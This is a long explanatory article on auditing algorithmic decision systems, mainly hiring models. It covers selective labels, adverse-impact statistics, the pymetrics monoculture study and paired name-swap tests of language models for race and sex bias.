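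Getting a single figure from the existing records takes strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that, among people with the same recorded details, the refused would have had the same outcomes on average as the accepted, and that every kind of person had a real chance of acceptance. When the decider knew things that the records omit, the paper derives only ranges, and only for certain measures of error. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because people whom every expert would refuse never appear among the accepted.

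A weaker assumption narrows the range of possible accuracies but doesn't reduce it to a single figure. If the auditor assumes only that refused applicants were no more likely to be suitable than shortlisted ones, at most 450 of the 600 refused applicants were suitable. The model then correctly refused at least 150, and its accuracy is at least 45%.

### Finding the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to accept some of the refused applicants at random. Suppose the employer draws 60 of the 600 by lottery, interviews them and finds 12 suitable. The employer can then estimate that about 120 of the 600 were suitable and 480 refusals were right, for an accuracy of 78%. Allowing for sampling error, the range is roughly 72% to 84%, instead of 30% to 90%.

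To learn this, the employer has interviewed 48 unsuitable people. If it can judge suitability only after six months on the job, it has to hire all 60. A lender would have to make loans that it expects to lose money on, and a court would have to release defendants whom its judges consider likely to flee. In the nursing care case, an insurer could keep paying for a random sample of patients whom it would otherwise have cut off, and record how long they still needed care. This would cost the insurer money without any loss to the patients.

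Li and colleagues studied a less wasteful way to learn about neglected applicants. They simulated two algorithms on résumés from a Fortune 500 firm hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The ordinary algorithm chose the candidates with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm raised the scores of candidates whose estimates were least certain, so it tended to pick people unlike those the firm had interviewed before.

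| Who chooses the interviewees | Estimated share who end up hired | Share who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring algorithm therefore led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary algorithm, but it still did much better than the recruiters. These estimates are based on outcomes for people the firm interviewed, so they also have the selective labels problem. "Hired" means that the firm made an offer and the candidate accepted it, which doesn't show how well that person did the job. The exploring algorithm's picks are less useful for an audit than picks made by lottery because they don't represent the refused applicants as a whole.

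An auditor can use differences between lenient and strict deciders to test a model without anyone accepting extra people. Suppose an employer randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two recruiters. The lenient one shortlists 500, and the strict one shortlists 400, of whom 290 prove suitable. The auditor takes the lenient recruiter's 500, whose outcomes she knows, and removes the 100 with the lowest model scores. If 310 of the remaining 400 proved suitable, the lenient recruiter and the model together did better than the strict recruiter with a shortlist of the same length. She can make this comparison without knowing how any refused applicant would have turned out. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this approach contraction and tests it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

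Kleinberg and colleagues used the same idea in New York, where the judge who heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer, and missed court dates fell by 9.9%. If the model had chosen which extra people to detain from those the lenient judges released, missed dates would have fallen by 20.1%. The paper's better-known estimate, that the model could reduce missed dates by about 25% without jailing more people, is less certain because the researchers had to estimate jailed defendants' outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records.

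The method is cheap, but it needs records of who decided each case, and something close to random assignment. It gives no information about people whom even the lenient decider refused. It also assumes that lenient and strict deciders are equally good at spotting things the records omit. Li and colleagues could examine this assumption because the firm they studied assigned applicants to screeners at random. Applicants picked by strict screeners did no better than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners weren't using valuable information missing from the records. If an employer has replaced all its recruiters with one model and one threshold, an auditor can no longer use differences in leniency between recruiters.

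The last remedy is to have experts review refused cases without knowing the verdict. If three experts each spend ten minutes on each of 60 files, the review takes 30 hours, and nobody has to hire or release anyone. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) develops a related idea for training models. Where experts consistently make the same decision, the method uses their agreement as a substitute for the missing outcome. One example is a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides that a report needs investigating. In simulations of this kind of gap, the method performed best in every scenario except the one designed to represent its failure.

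Expert review measures agreement with experts, who may all make the same mistake. If most recruiters mark people down for a career break, three of them will probably agree that the model was right to refuse an applicant who took one. Adding a small lottery would let the employer check the experts' opinions against some real outcomes.

### Equal treatment is not good judgement

Suppose a model approves 40% of applicants by lottery. It would approve men and women at about the same rate, so its impact ratio would be close to 1. It would pass a check for bias between groups but be useless for hiring. An auditor has to test separately for *validity*, which is whether the model can pick out the better candidates.

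Eightfold's study tested accuracy against employers' past choices. A candidate counted as successful after reaching a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. But recruiters make mistakes, and a model that repeated all their decisions, including the mistakes, would get a perfect score. Castleman, Shen and colleagues raise this objection in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* and propose a test that needs no hiring records. They presented the paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

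In the researchers' test, a valid screener should prefer a candidate who has every relevant qualification another has plus at least one more, and should have no preference between candidates with the same relevant qualifications. The researchers collected 186 job adverts from the recruitment platform Greenhouse and had language models sort the qualifications in each into required and preferred. They then generated a basic résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They removed one, two or three of these to make a weaker candidate, and added the same number of preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. For equal pairs, they reworded the basic résumé and added details, such as names or awards, that suggested a different race or sex.

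Nine language models received the pairs in random order and could choose a candidate or decline. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote résumés for the test, in case a model favoured its own writing. The table gives the share of unequal pairs in which five of the nine chose the better candidate, first for Claude's résumés and then for Gemini's.

| Model tested | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
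|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 97%, 99% | 99%, 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 93%, 98% | 98%, 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82%, 88% | 94%, 96% | 98%, 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50%, 59% | 74%, 90% | 86%, 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 66%, 77% | 76%, 88% |

These models are now at least a year old, and the larger and newer ones did better. The hardest column probably matters most, since applicants for a competitive job are often closely matched. Declining to choose accounted for 93% of a typical model's errors. That is much less harmful than choosing the worse candidate if a person then reads both files, but many real systems must rank everyone and don't let the model decline.

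The researchers also ran the test on real résumés that people had posted anonymously on Reddit. The models chose the better candidate nine percentage points less often on average, though the order of the models stayed much the same. In this version, Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose in 98% of the equal pairs, and GPT-5 in 92%. When one candidate was better, Llama chose that candidate only 43% of the time, against 87% for GPT-5. Llama was neutral between equals largely because it declined to choose so often. An auditor who looked only at equal pairs would prefer Llama and miss how often it failed to choose the better candidate.

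A model can also fail in the opposite way. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at finding the stronger candidate, but it still favoured some groups when the researchers made it choose between equally strong candidates. Castleman and colleagues conclude that an audit should measure validity and fairness separately.

An employer can run the test on its own job adverts at little expense. Its main weakness is that real candidates rarely differ so neatly. One may have two more years of experience while the other has a better degree, and the principle doesn't determine which of them a valid screener should choose. The test also uses the advert as the standard, so if the advert lists a requirement that doesn't help anyone do the job, a model that follows it will still score well. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a valid screener.

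### Where verdicts are easier to audit

In one respect, verdicts are easier to audit than text, because checking whether two verdicts match takes no interpretation. Two chatbot answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so a person or another model has to compare them. If an auditor sends the same application 200 times and gets 188 approvals and 12 refusals, those counts measure how inconsistent the model is on that case. A second auditor can repeat the test and compare the counts.

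Cen and Alur make a broader case for evidence that an auditor gathers by sending a system inputs and recording its outputs. She can attribute the results to the system itself, which is harder with evidence about how developers built it. Because her test doesn't depend on how the model works, she can reuse it after the vendor retrains the model, or on a competitor's product. She can also run it before anyone uses the model on real people.

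Counts also suit standard hypothesis testing, which Cen and Alur compare to a legal presumption. Suppose a vendor claims that its model wrongly rejects at most 1% of plainly covered insurance bills. The auditor presumes the claim is true, so she sends the model 500 such bills and expects at most about five rejections, but she gets 12. Even a model with an error rate of exactly 1% would reject 12 or more in only about one test in 200, so she has good grounds to dispute the claim. The burden of proof is on her, and she can decide before the test how much risk of wrongly accusing the vendor she will accept.

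The calculation works because the policy determines the right answer for each bill. With 500 job applications, she could count the approvals but would not know how many were correct. She can still detect changes without knowing the right answers. When the vendor releases a new version, she can send the same 500 bills again and list every verdict that differs. If nine bills have changed from "pay" to "reject", she can review those nine.

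## What can records of past verdicts reveal?

If a deployer has kept a model's verdicts on real people, often many thousands of them, an auditor can study those instead of sending the model new cases. To audit a hiring model's outcomes, she sorts the verdicts by job and by the applicants' race, sex or age, then compares selection rates. She can do this without access to the model and without deciding whether any single verdict was right. But her result depends heavily on which verdicts she groups together.

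### Measuring a gap between groups

The impact ratio measures how large a gap is, and a two-sample z-test measures how easily chance could have produced it. Suppose the group of concern has n applicants and a selection rate of s, and the group with the highest selection rate, S, has N applicants. The impact ratio is r = s ÷ S. The 0.8 rule of thumb for this ratio, the *four-fifths rule*, comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978.

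The z-test starts by supposing that both groups had the same chance of selection. The best estimate of that chance is the selection rate for the two groups combined:

p = (sn + SN) ÷ (n + N)

The test then divides the observed gap by the standard deviation that chance alone would give it:

z = (S − s) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/N)]

If two groups had equal chances, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in only about one comparison in 20. An auditor who applies both tests reports *adverse impact* when r is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

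An auditor needs both the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates and the z-score of the gap between them, because either can mislead on its own. If a residency programme's model accepts 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67 but z is only 0.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If a bank's model approves 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, z is 4.5 but the ratio is 0.98, so the gap is real but small.

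The ratio also works poorly when most people get the favourable verdict. An insurer that pays 98% of claims from one group and 90% from another has a ratio of 0.92, which passes. Yet it rejects the second group's claims five times as often (10% against 2%), so an auditor of claims should also compare rejection rates.

The 1978 guidelines may soon lose their official standing. On 16 October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, submitted for government review a rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version. Those parts are expected to include the guidance on identifying adverse impact, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Employers would remain liable for unjustified disparities, because that liability comes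 from the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The EEOC had already told its staff in 2025 to close most pending investigations based only on disparities, but applicants can still sue, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. Auditors can use the formulas without the guidelines, but they may find it harder to get the data, because a separate EEOC proposal would end the guidelines' requirement to keep records that allow comparisons by race and sex.

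### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose one vendor's model screens applicants for two jobs.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 300 of 500 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 for Black applicants | 3.7 |
| Job B | 250 of 500 (50%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.83 for White applicants | 3.0 |
| Both jobs pooled | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 280 of 500 (56%) | 0.98 for White applicants | 0.4 |

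Job A fails both tests. If the model had passed Black applicants at the same rate as White applicants, 20 more would have passed. The gap disappears in the pooled figures because four out of five Black applicants applied for Job B, where they did better than White applicants, but that doesn't help the Black applicants the model rejected for Job A.

Pooling records across jobs can also create a gap between groups even when each job selects both groups at the same rate. Suppose Job C selects 60% of each group and Job D selects 20% of each. If 400 of 500 White applicants apply for C and the rest for D, while 400 of 500 Black applicants apply for D and the rest for C, the pooled selection rates are 52% for White applicants and 28% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.54.

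Analysing each job separately avoids this problem but leaves fewer applicants in each comparison. If Job A had a tenth as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would fall to 1.2. An auditor of a small employer may therefore find no statistically significant gap even when there is a real one.

### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) that pooling hid gaps of this kind in the records of pymetrics, the vendor that assesses applicants through computer games. The company gave the researchers about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022, which 3.4 million people had made for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. It had no right to veto their findings.

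The games measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning ability. To build a model for an employer, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job as examples of good candidates, and random profiles from its database for comparison. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". Some employers saw three or five tiers instead. The researchers used the 0.5 cut-off throughout, as pymetrics does in its own published results.

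Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8, which agreed with pymetrics's earlier research. The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race.

An auditor who runs hundreds of tests will get some false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing 772 fair positions would produce about 39. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence to flag a position, so that on average no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms.

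| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

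About a tenth of the positions received a quarter of Black applicants' submissions because some positions attract far more applicants than others. The z-test probably adds to the difference between those two shares, since it detects a gap more easily in a large applicant pool. Some of the positions that passed with fewer applicants may have had gaps just as wide.

If the models had recommended Black applicants in the flagged positions at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have passed, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points.

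Even grouping similar jobs hid most of these gaps. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but eight of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only field where the combined ratio fell below 0.8 for any racial group, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. The researchers recommend that auditors test each position separately, and note that official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers.

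Few positions showed adverse impact by sex alone, with 17 against women and one against men. When the researchers combined race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 25.87% for all Black applicants, because comparing more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, partly by chance, so any other group is more likely to fall below four-fifths of it.

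These results are surprising because pymetrics says it adjusts each model to avoid adverse impact before release. In an earlier company-funded study, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that training included a constraint against adverse impact. One possible explanation is that later applicants differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, Bana said she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice. She attributed the contrast with earlier research mainly to pooling. She also said the earlier work covered far fewer positions, some of them outside the United States.

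### Rejection by every employer

When someone applies to four employers that all use pymetrics, the four judgements have a common basis, because the company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days. One bad session could therefore hurt every such application she makes in that time. The researchers also found 42 models that served more than one employer, and an applicant to two positions that use the same model gets the same score for both.

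Bommasani and colleagues use the term *systemic rejection* when the models recommend against someone for every position she applies for. This happened to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. To judge whether these figures are high, the researchers calculated how often systemic rejection would happen if the decisions for each position were independent. For example, if the rejection rates for two positions were 40% and 50%, then 20% of people who applied for both would be rejected from both (0.4 × 0.5).

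The pymetrics models rejected 41.8% of applicants on average. If decisions were independent and all had that rejection rate, roughly 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴), and roughly 0.02% of people who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The researchers calculated this more exactly using each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications, systemic rejection (being rejected from every position a person applied to) was significantly more common than independence predicted. The result for four applications is firmer because it comes from 35,712 people, while the result for ten comes from only 522, about 21 of whom were rejected every time.

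Differences in applicants' quality can push the number of repeated rejections above what independence predicts, so an excess doesn't by itself show that a shared vendor caused them. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and fail any given screen 20% of the time, while the other half are weak and fail 60% of the time. The average failure rate is 40%, so independence predicts that 2.6% of applicants will fail all four of four screens. The true share is 6.6%, even with four unconnected recruiters, because the weak applicants are more likely to fail each screen. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding.

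The researchers compared the pymetrics records with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The experiment's results were close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Among fictitious applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard back from no company, against a predicted 33.3%. The researchers conclude that the excess of applicants rejected everywhere in the pymetrics records may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

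The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing, which removed the most common reason for repeated rejection, that some applicants are weaker than others. Their experiment also covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics applicants came from many countries and applied for jobs up to director level. Because the game results were shared, the vendor very likely contributed to the excess, but the records don't show how much.

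### Running the old models again

Ordinary hiring records contain verdicts only for the jobs people applied for. Someone with four rejections may have chosen four unsuitable jobs, and a researcher can't ask the recruiters at every other firm to judge her too. Researchers could obtain the missing verdicts from pymetrics models because the models are deterministic, meaning that the same game results always produce the same score.

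Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their stored game results through 495 models. The company had changed its computer systems over the years and could produce results for only 939 of the applicants. That gave the researchers about 465,000 verdicts, most of them for jobs the person had never applied for.

All 939 applicants got a recommendation from at least one of the 495 models. The least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them, or about 11%. If she had picked ten of the models at random, she would still have had about a one in three chance of being rejected by all ten.

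Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each applicant, they listed the models that had assessed her applications, then added every model that shared at least one applicant with those. For example, the list for someone who had applied for an analyst job might gain the model for a consulting job that another applicant for the analyst job had tried. The average list grew from 1.23 models to 145. The researchers then drew a fixed number of models from each list and measured the share of applicants who got only rejections. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring that share below 0.1%, but would have needed only 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an application to the next stage, so an applicant who wanted an interview would probably need to apply more widely.

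An auditor could use the same method to investigate the gap at Job A. Black applicants for Job A and Job B are different people, so their selection rates might differ because the applicants differ or because the models do. If she ran both models on the same set of applicants, any difference in the results would come from the models. She would need the old model versions and the original inputs, which many deployers may not have kept. If a language model can answer differently each time, she would also have to run each case repeatedly. The results would show what verdict a person would have received, but not how that person would have done in the job.

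### Would separate algorithms leave fewer people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the idea that shared algorithms shut more people out of work. They argue that if the number of jobs and applicants is fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whichever algorithms employers use. For example, if two firms each want one person and both rank A above B above C, one hires A, the other hires B, and C gets no job. Different rankings would still leave one of the three without a job.

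The pymetrics models compare each applicant with a fixed cut-off instead of ranking everyone. Hedden and Raghavan agree that separate algorithms would get more people into work if firms hired everyone above a fixed cut-off, but they argue that this assumes more jobs exist when firms use separate algorithms. They also see little value in passing a screen unless it changes who gets hired.

Bommasani and colleagues focus on whether a person ever considers the application. Their data show recommendations but not who found work, so they can't refute the argument about the number of jobs. In Hedden and Raghavan's basic model, every firm considers everyone who is still available. In the pymetrics records, however, 84% of people applied for only one position, though they may have applied elsewhere through other systems. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their analysis is theoretical and leaves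 out frictions in real hiring markets.

Even if the total stays constant, the same people could lose every year. Hedden and Raghavan show that separate algorithms can cause this too. Suppose two firms each hire one person. If one ranks A above B above C and the other ranks C above B above A, they hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is rejected twice. With a single shared ranking, the same reversal would have changed who was rejected.

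Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm makes the same mistake everywhere. In their simulations, firms whose algorithms made independent errors hired better candidates overall than firms sharing one equally accurate algorithm. Separate algorithms were also better at discovering good candidates who looked worse than they were on early evidence. A single algorithm that combined all the separate estimates produced the best hires, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could easily build one.

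They also suggest that sharing an algorithm could make discrimination easier to detect, because hiring outcomes then depend directly on one system. The pymetrics study gives this some support, since one vendor's records let five researchers examine 156 employers at once. But pymetrics had the same kind of records, and its own pooled analysis had not revealed the gaps.

### What the records leave out

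Race was missing for about 60% of the pymetrics applicants. Employers chose whether to let pymetrics ask about race, so the applicants without this data may be concentrated at particular firms. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the problem, because they left out positions with too little data and didn't count affected applicants whose race was unknown.

Missing data could also distort the selection rates in either direction. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 Black applicants for Job A passed. Suppose only 40 of the 100 had given their race. If 24 of the 40 who gave their race had passed, the records would show a 60% selection rate and no gap. If only eight had passed, they would show a 20% rate and a ratio of 0.33. Errors this large would require a strong link between giving one's race and doing well in the games, which seems unlikely, but a weaker link can't be ruled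 out from the records.

The data end in 2022, a few months after another company bought pymetrics, so they don't show how pymetrics' current models behave. Other vendors screen résumés or use language models, and their gaps may be larger, smaller or in different places. The researchers also didn't see what hiring managers did with the recommendations. They treat "do not recommend" as a likely rejection because an average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. Other research has found that where there are fewer applications, recruiters shortlist 18% to 31% of the applicants that software ranked in the bottom half.

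The study also didn't measure job performance, so it can't show whether the models picked good employees or whether the people they repeatedly rejected would have done the work well.

A disparity in the records also doesn't establish what caused it. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, claims that "these tools increase racial bias". The data don't support that claim, because they don't show whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The summary also says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact. In the paper, 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions, and the share of applicants is 30.7%. Fortune (2026) reported the figure correctly.

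Bana was more cautious in her interview with Smith, saying the paper contains no causal evidence. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. In one game, players pop balloons to show how much risk they will take, and someone who has known poverty may play more carefully than someone who has always had money. She also suspects that many of the employees whose results trained the models came from workforces that weren't very diverse, though the researchers had no data on this. Some games may also measure a skill the job requires, and the applicants may have differed in it.

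Each explanation would call for a different response. A vendor might drop the balloon game, retrain the model on a wider set of employees, or defend the test as relevant to the job. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't determine whether a different model would have served an employer equally well while producing a smaller gap. To find out, someone would need the vendor's training data, as well as its verdicts, to build and compare alternative models.

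## What do tests with altered applications show?

Past verdicts can show that a model passed one group less often than another, but not whether the cause was the group itself or some other difference between the applicants. An auditor can rule out other differences with a *paired test*, in which she sends the model two versions of one application that differ in a single detail, such as the applicant's name, and compares the verdicts. She needs only black-box access. She doesn't need to know which verdict is correct, because changing the name shouldn't change the verdict.

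### From fictitious applicants to models

Researchers tested people this way long before they tested models. Gaebler and colleagues note that social scientists and government agencies have used altered documents for at least fifty years to study discrimination in hiring, housing and prosecutors' charging decisions. In the best-known example, "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job adverts with fictitious résumés under White-sounding or Black-sounding names. Employers called back the applicants with White-sounding names more often. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces current audits of hiring models back to this design.

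Models are easier to test than employers. A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, so researchers have to send different versions to different employers or disguise the similarity. If a model handles each request separately, the first version can't affect its decision on the second. The auditor can therefore compare two decisions on identical qualifications, and repeat this thousands of times.

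An auditor can alter any detail that shouldn't affect the decision. At an insurer, that could be the policyholder's age on a bill where age is irrelevant to coverage. Chad Markey, the residency applicant, varied the stated reason for a leave of absence, although he could test only his own reconstruction of the software.

### Only the pairs that differ count

An auditor could send each of 1,170 applications to a hiring model twice, once under a name that signals a White applicant and once under one that signals a Black applicant.

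| | Black-name version shortlisted | Black-name version refused |
|---|---|---|
| White-name version shortlisted | 550 | 47 |
| White-name version refused | 23 | 550 |

The model shortlists 597 of the White-name versions (51%) and 573 of the Black-name versions (49%). In 1,100 pairs the two verdicts match, so those pairs give no information about which name the model favours. *McNemar's test*, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 70. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-name version passed, and c the number in which only the Black-name version passed. If names have no effect, each of these pairs is equally likely to fall in b or c, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

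z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

and the auditor reads it like the z-test for two separate groups, with the same limit of 1.96. Here z is 24 ÷ √70, or 2.9, which is good evidence of a small gap. If she ignored the pairing and applied the two-group test to the same verdicts, she would get only 1.0 and find nothing.

Pairing helps because applicants differ far more from each other than two versions of one application do. With separate groups, the auditor has to collect enough people for the differences in their qualifications to average out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap d at the 5% significance level, when about half of applicants pass, she needs

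n = 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ d²

people in each group, where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For a gap of 2 percentage points, that is about 9,800 per group. With pairs, the 0.5 becomes f − d², where f is the share of pairs whose verdicts differ. If 6% of pairs differ, she needs about 1,170 pairs. That is 2,340 verdicts instead of 19,600.

The saving depends on f. If the model were so erratic that half of all pairs received conflicting verdicts, she would need about 9,800 pairs, and pairing would save her nothing. McNemar's test can also miss this kind of instability. If b and c were both 300, z would be 0, although more than half of the pairs would have conflicting verdicts. An auditor should therefore report f as well as z, and send some identical applications twice to find out how many verdicts change when the name stays the same.

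### The Texas teaching applications

Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to real applications in 2024. They got 1,373 teaching applications from the Texas school district through a public records request and used the 801 that had both a résumé and a recorded interview. They removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and other details, such as a mention of a husband. They then inserted new names from North Carolina's voter register, using a statistical model to find the twenty full names that most strongly signalled each combination of race and sex. They drew each applicant's new college at random from three comparable Texas universities, so that the college didn't indicate race or sex.

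The researchers also asked each model to state the race and sex of the invented applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended groups more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a finding of no difference could mean that the model had not connected the name with a group.

The published study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), again found that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. Its supplemental material covers 11 models, up from eight in the first version, and converts the differences in ratings into differences in hiring rates. These were a few percentage points, and were largest at the strictest cut-offs.

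To see whether the result depended on the set-up, Gaebler and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with four rewordings of the instructions. They also tried it without the interviews, with an explicit instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and with a mostly White district in West Virginia in place of the racially diverse Texas one. The general pattern persisted each time. They suspect that the pattern came from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct biases. They did not test this explanation, and newer models have replaced all those they studied.

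### Contradictory findings

Other audits found gaps in the opposite direction. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several. In one, models gave less favourable advice about people whose names are associated with women and racial minorities, and Black women fared worst across 42 prompt templates. In another, models asked to write hiring emails favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones, though the pattern changed with the wording of the request. A third used 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries and found an advantage for names that suggested White women.

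Small samples don't explain the disagreement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), by Gao, Jiang and Yan, tested each of fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of Black and White résumés. If the two résumés received different decisions in 6% of pairs, a test of that size would probably detect a gap of less than half a percentage point. Vohra and Ravikiran report that the direction of the gap in this study reversed between older and newer models.

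The wording of the job advert may also affect a model's decisions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied this wording and told the models each candidate's race or sex outright. Some models favoured non-White candidates over White ones when the advert used inclusive language, and some disadvantaged non-White candidates when it used language about cultural fit. An audit that used a single advert would have found only one of these effects.

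Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026) suggests that the format of the question can change the result. Lukk asked models to allocate charitable aid. The models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of those claimants when ranking appeals side by side. If this were true in general, two careful auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one asked for ratings and the other for rankings.

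### An audit of three domains and three formats

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to models from five developers: Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each domain they used 12 invented profiles without names and paired each with 40 full names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no verdict on it, and ranked profiles in groups of four, with ties allowed.

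A ranking test that shows one résumé four times under four names is obviously a test. The researchers therefore also built groups of four profiles that differed in quality, as they would on a real shortlist, so that no single request looked like an audit. They rotated the names across many groups so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position on the list.

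None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men, in each format and domain. On the yes-or-no question in hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, or about one verdict out of the 600 in each group.

The ratings showed a hint of the earlier pattern. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants, equivalent to one extra point for about one applicant in 21. The 95% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.092, so the result would have been barely significant on its own. The gap is about half the 0.090 points Lukk found in the aid experiment. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a reader could see a small, consistent advantage. In an exploratory rerun with two models allowed to reason before answering, the gap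 shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009.

### Could the audit have found a gap?

Finding no disparity means little if the method could not have detected one. To test theirs, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked what their analysis recovered.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
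| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method recovered the two larger disparities clearly. The estimates for the smaller ones were close to the planted values, but their intervals included zero, so an auditor who didn't know the disparities had been planted could not have reported a gap. The disagreement in the literature is about effects of roughly that size.

The researchers also calculated a *detection floor* for each measure, the smallest true gap that the test would have an 80% chance of finding. They compared the floors with the effects from the aid experiment, which were 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions.

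| | Floor for ratings | Floor for rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 points | 0.251 positions |
| Lending | 0.042 points | 0.132 positions |
| Triage | 0.026 points | 0.232 positions |

The rating tests in all three domains were sensitive enough to detect a penalty as large as the one in the aid experiment, but none of the ranking tests was. The researchers therefore added 12,000 ranked applications in hiring, which lowered the smallest penalty that test could detect to 0.074 positions. The new estimate was close enough to zero to rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions, and therefore one as large as in the aid experiment. The researchers reported this extension separately because they decided on it after seeing the first result. They did not extend the lending and triage rankings, where a penalty as large as in the aid experiment could still exist.

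The researchers also reran the original aid materials on their five models. Both estimates had the same signs as Lukk's, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Something about the aid materials may produce the reversal, but the researchers didn't identify what.

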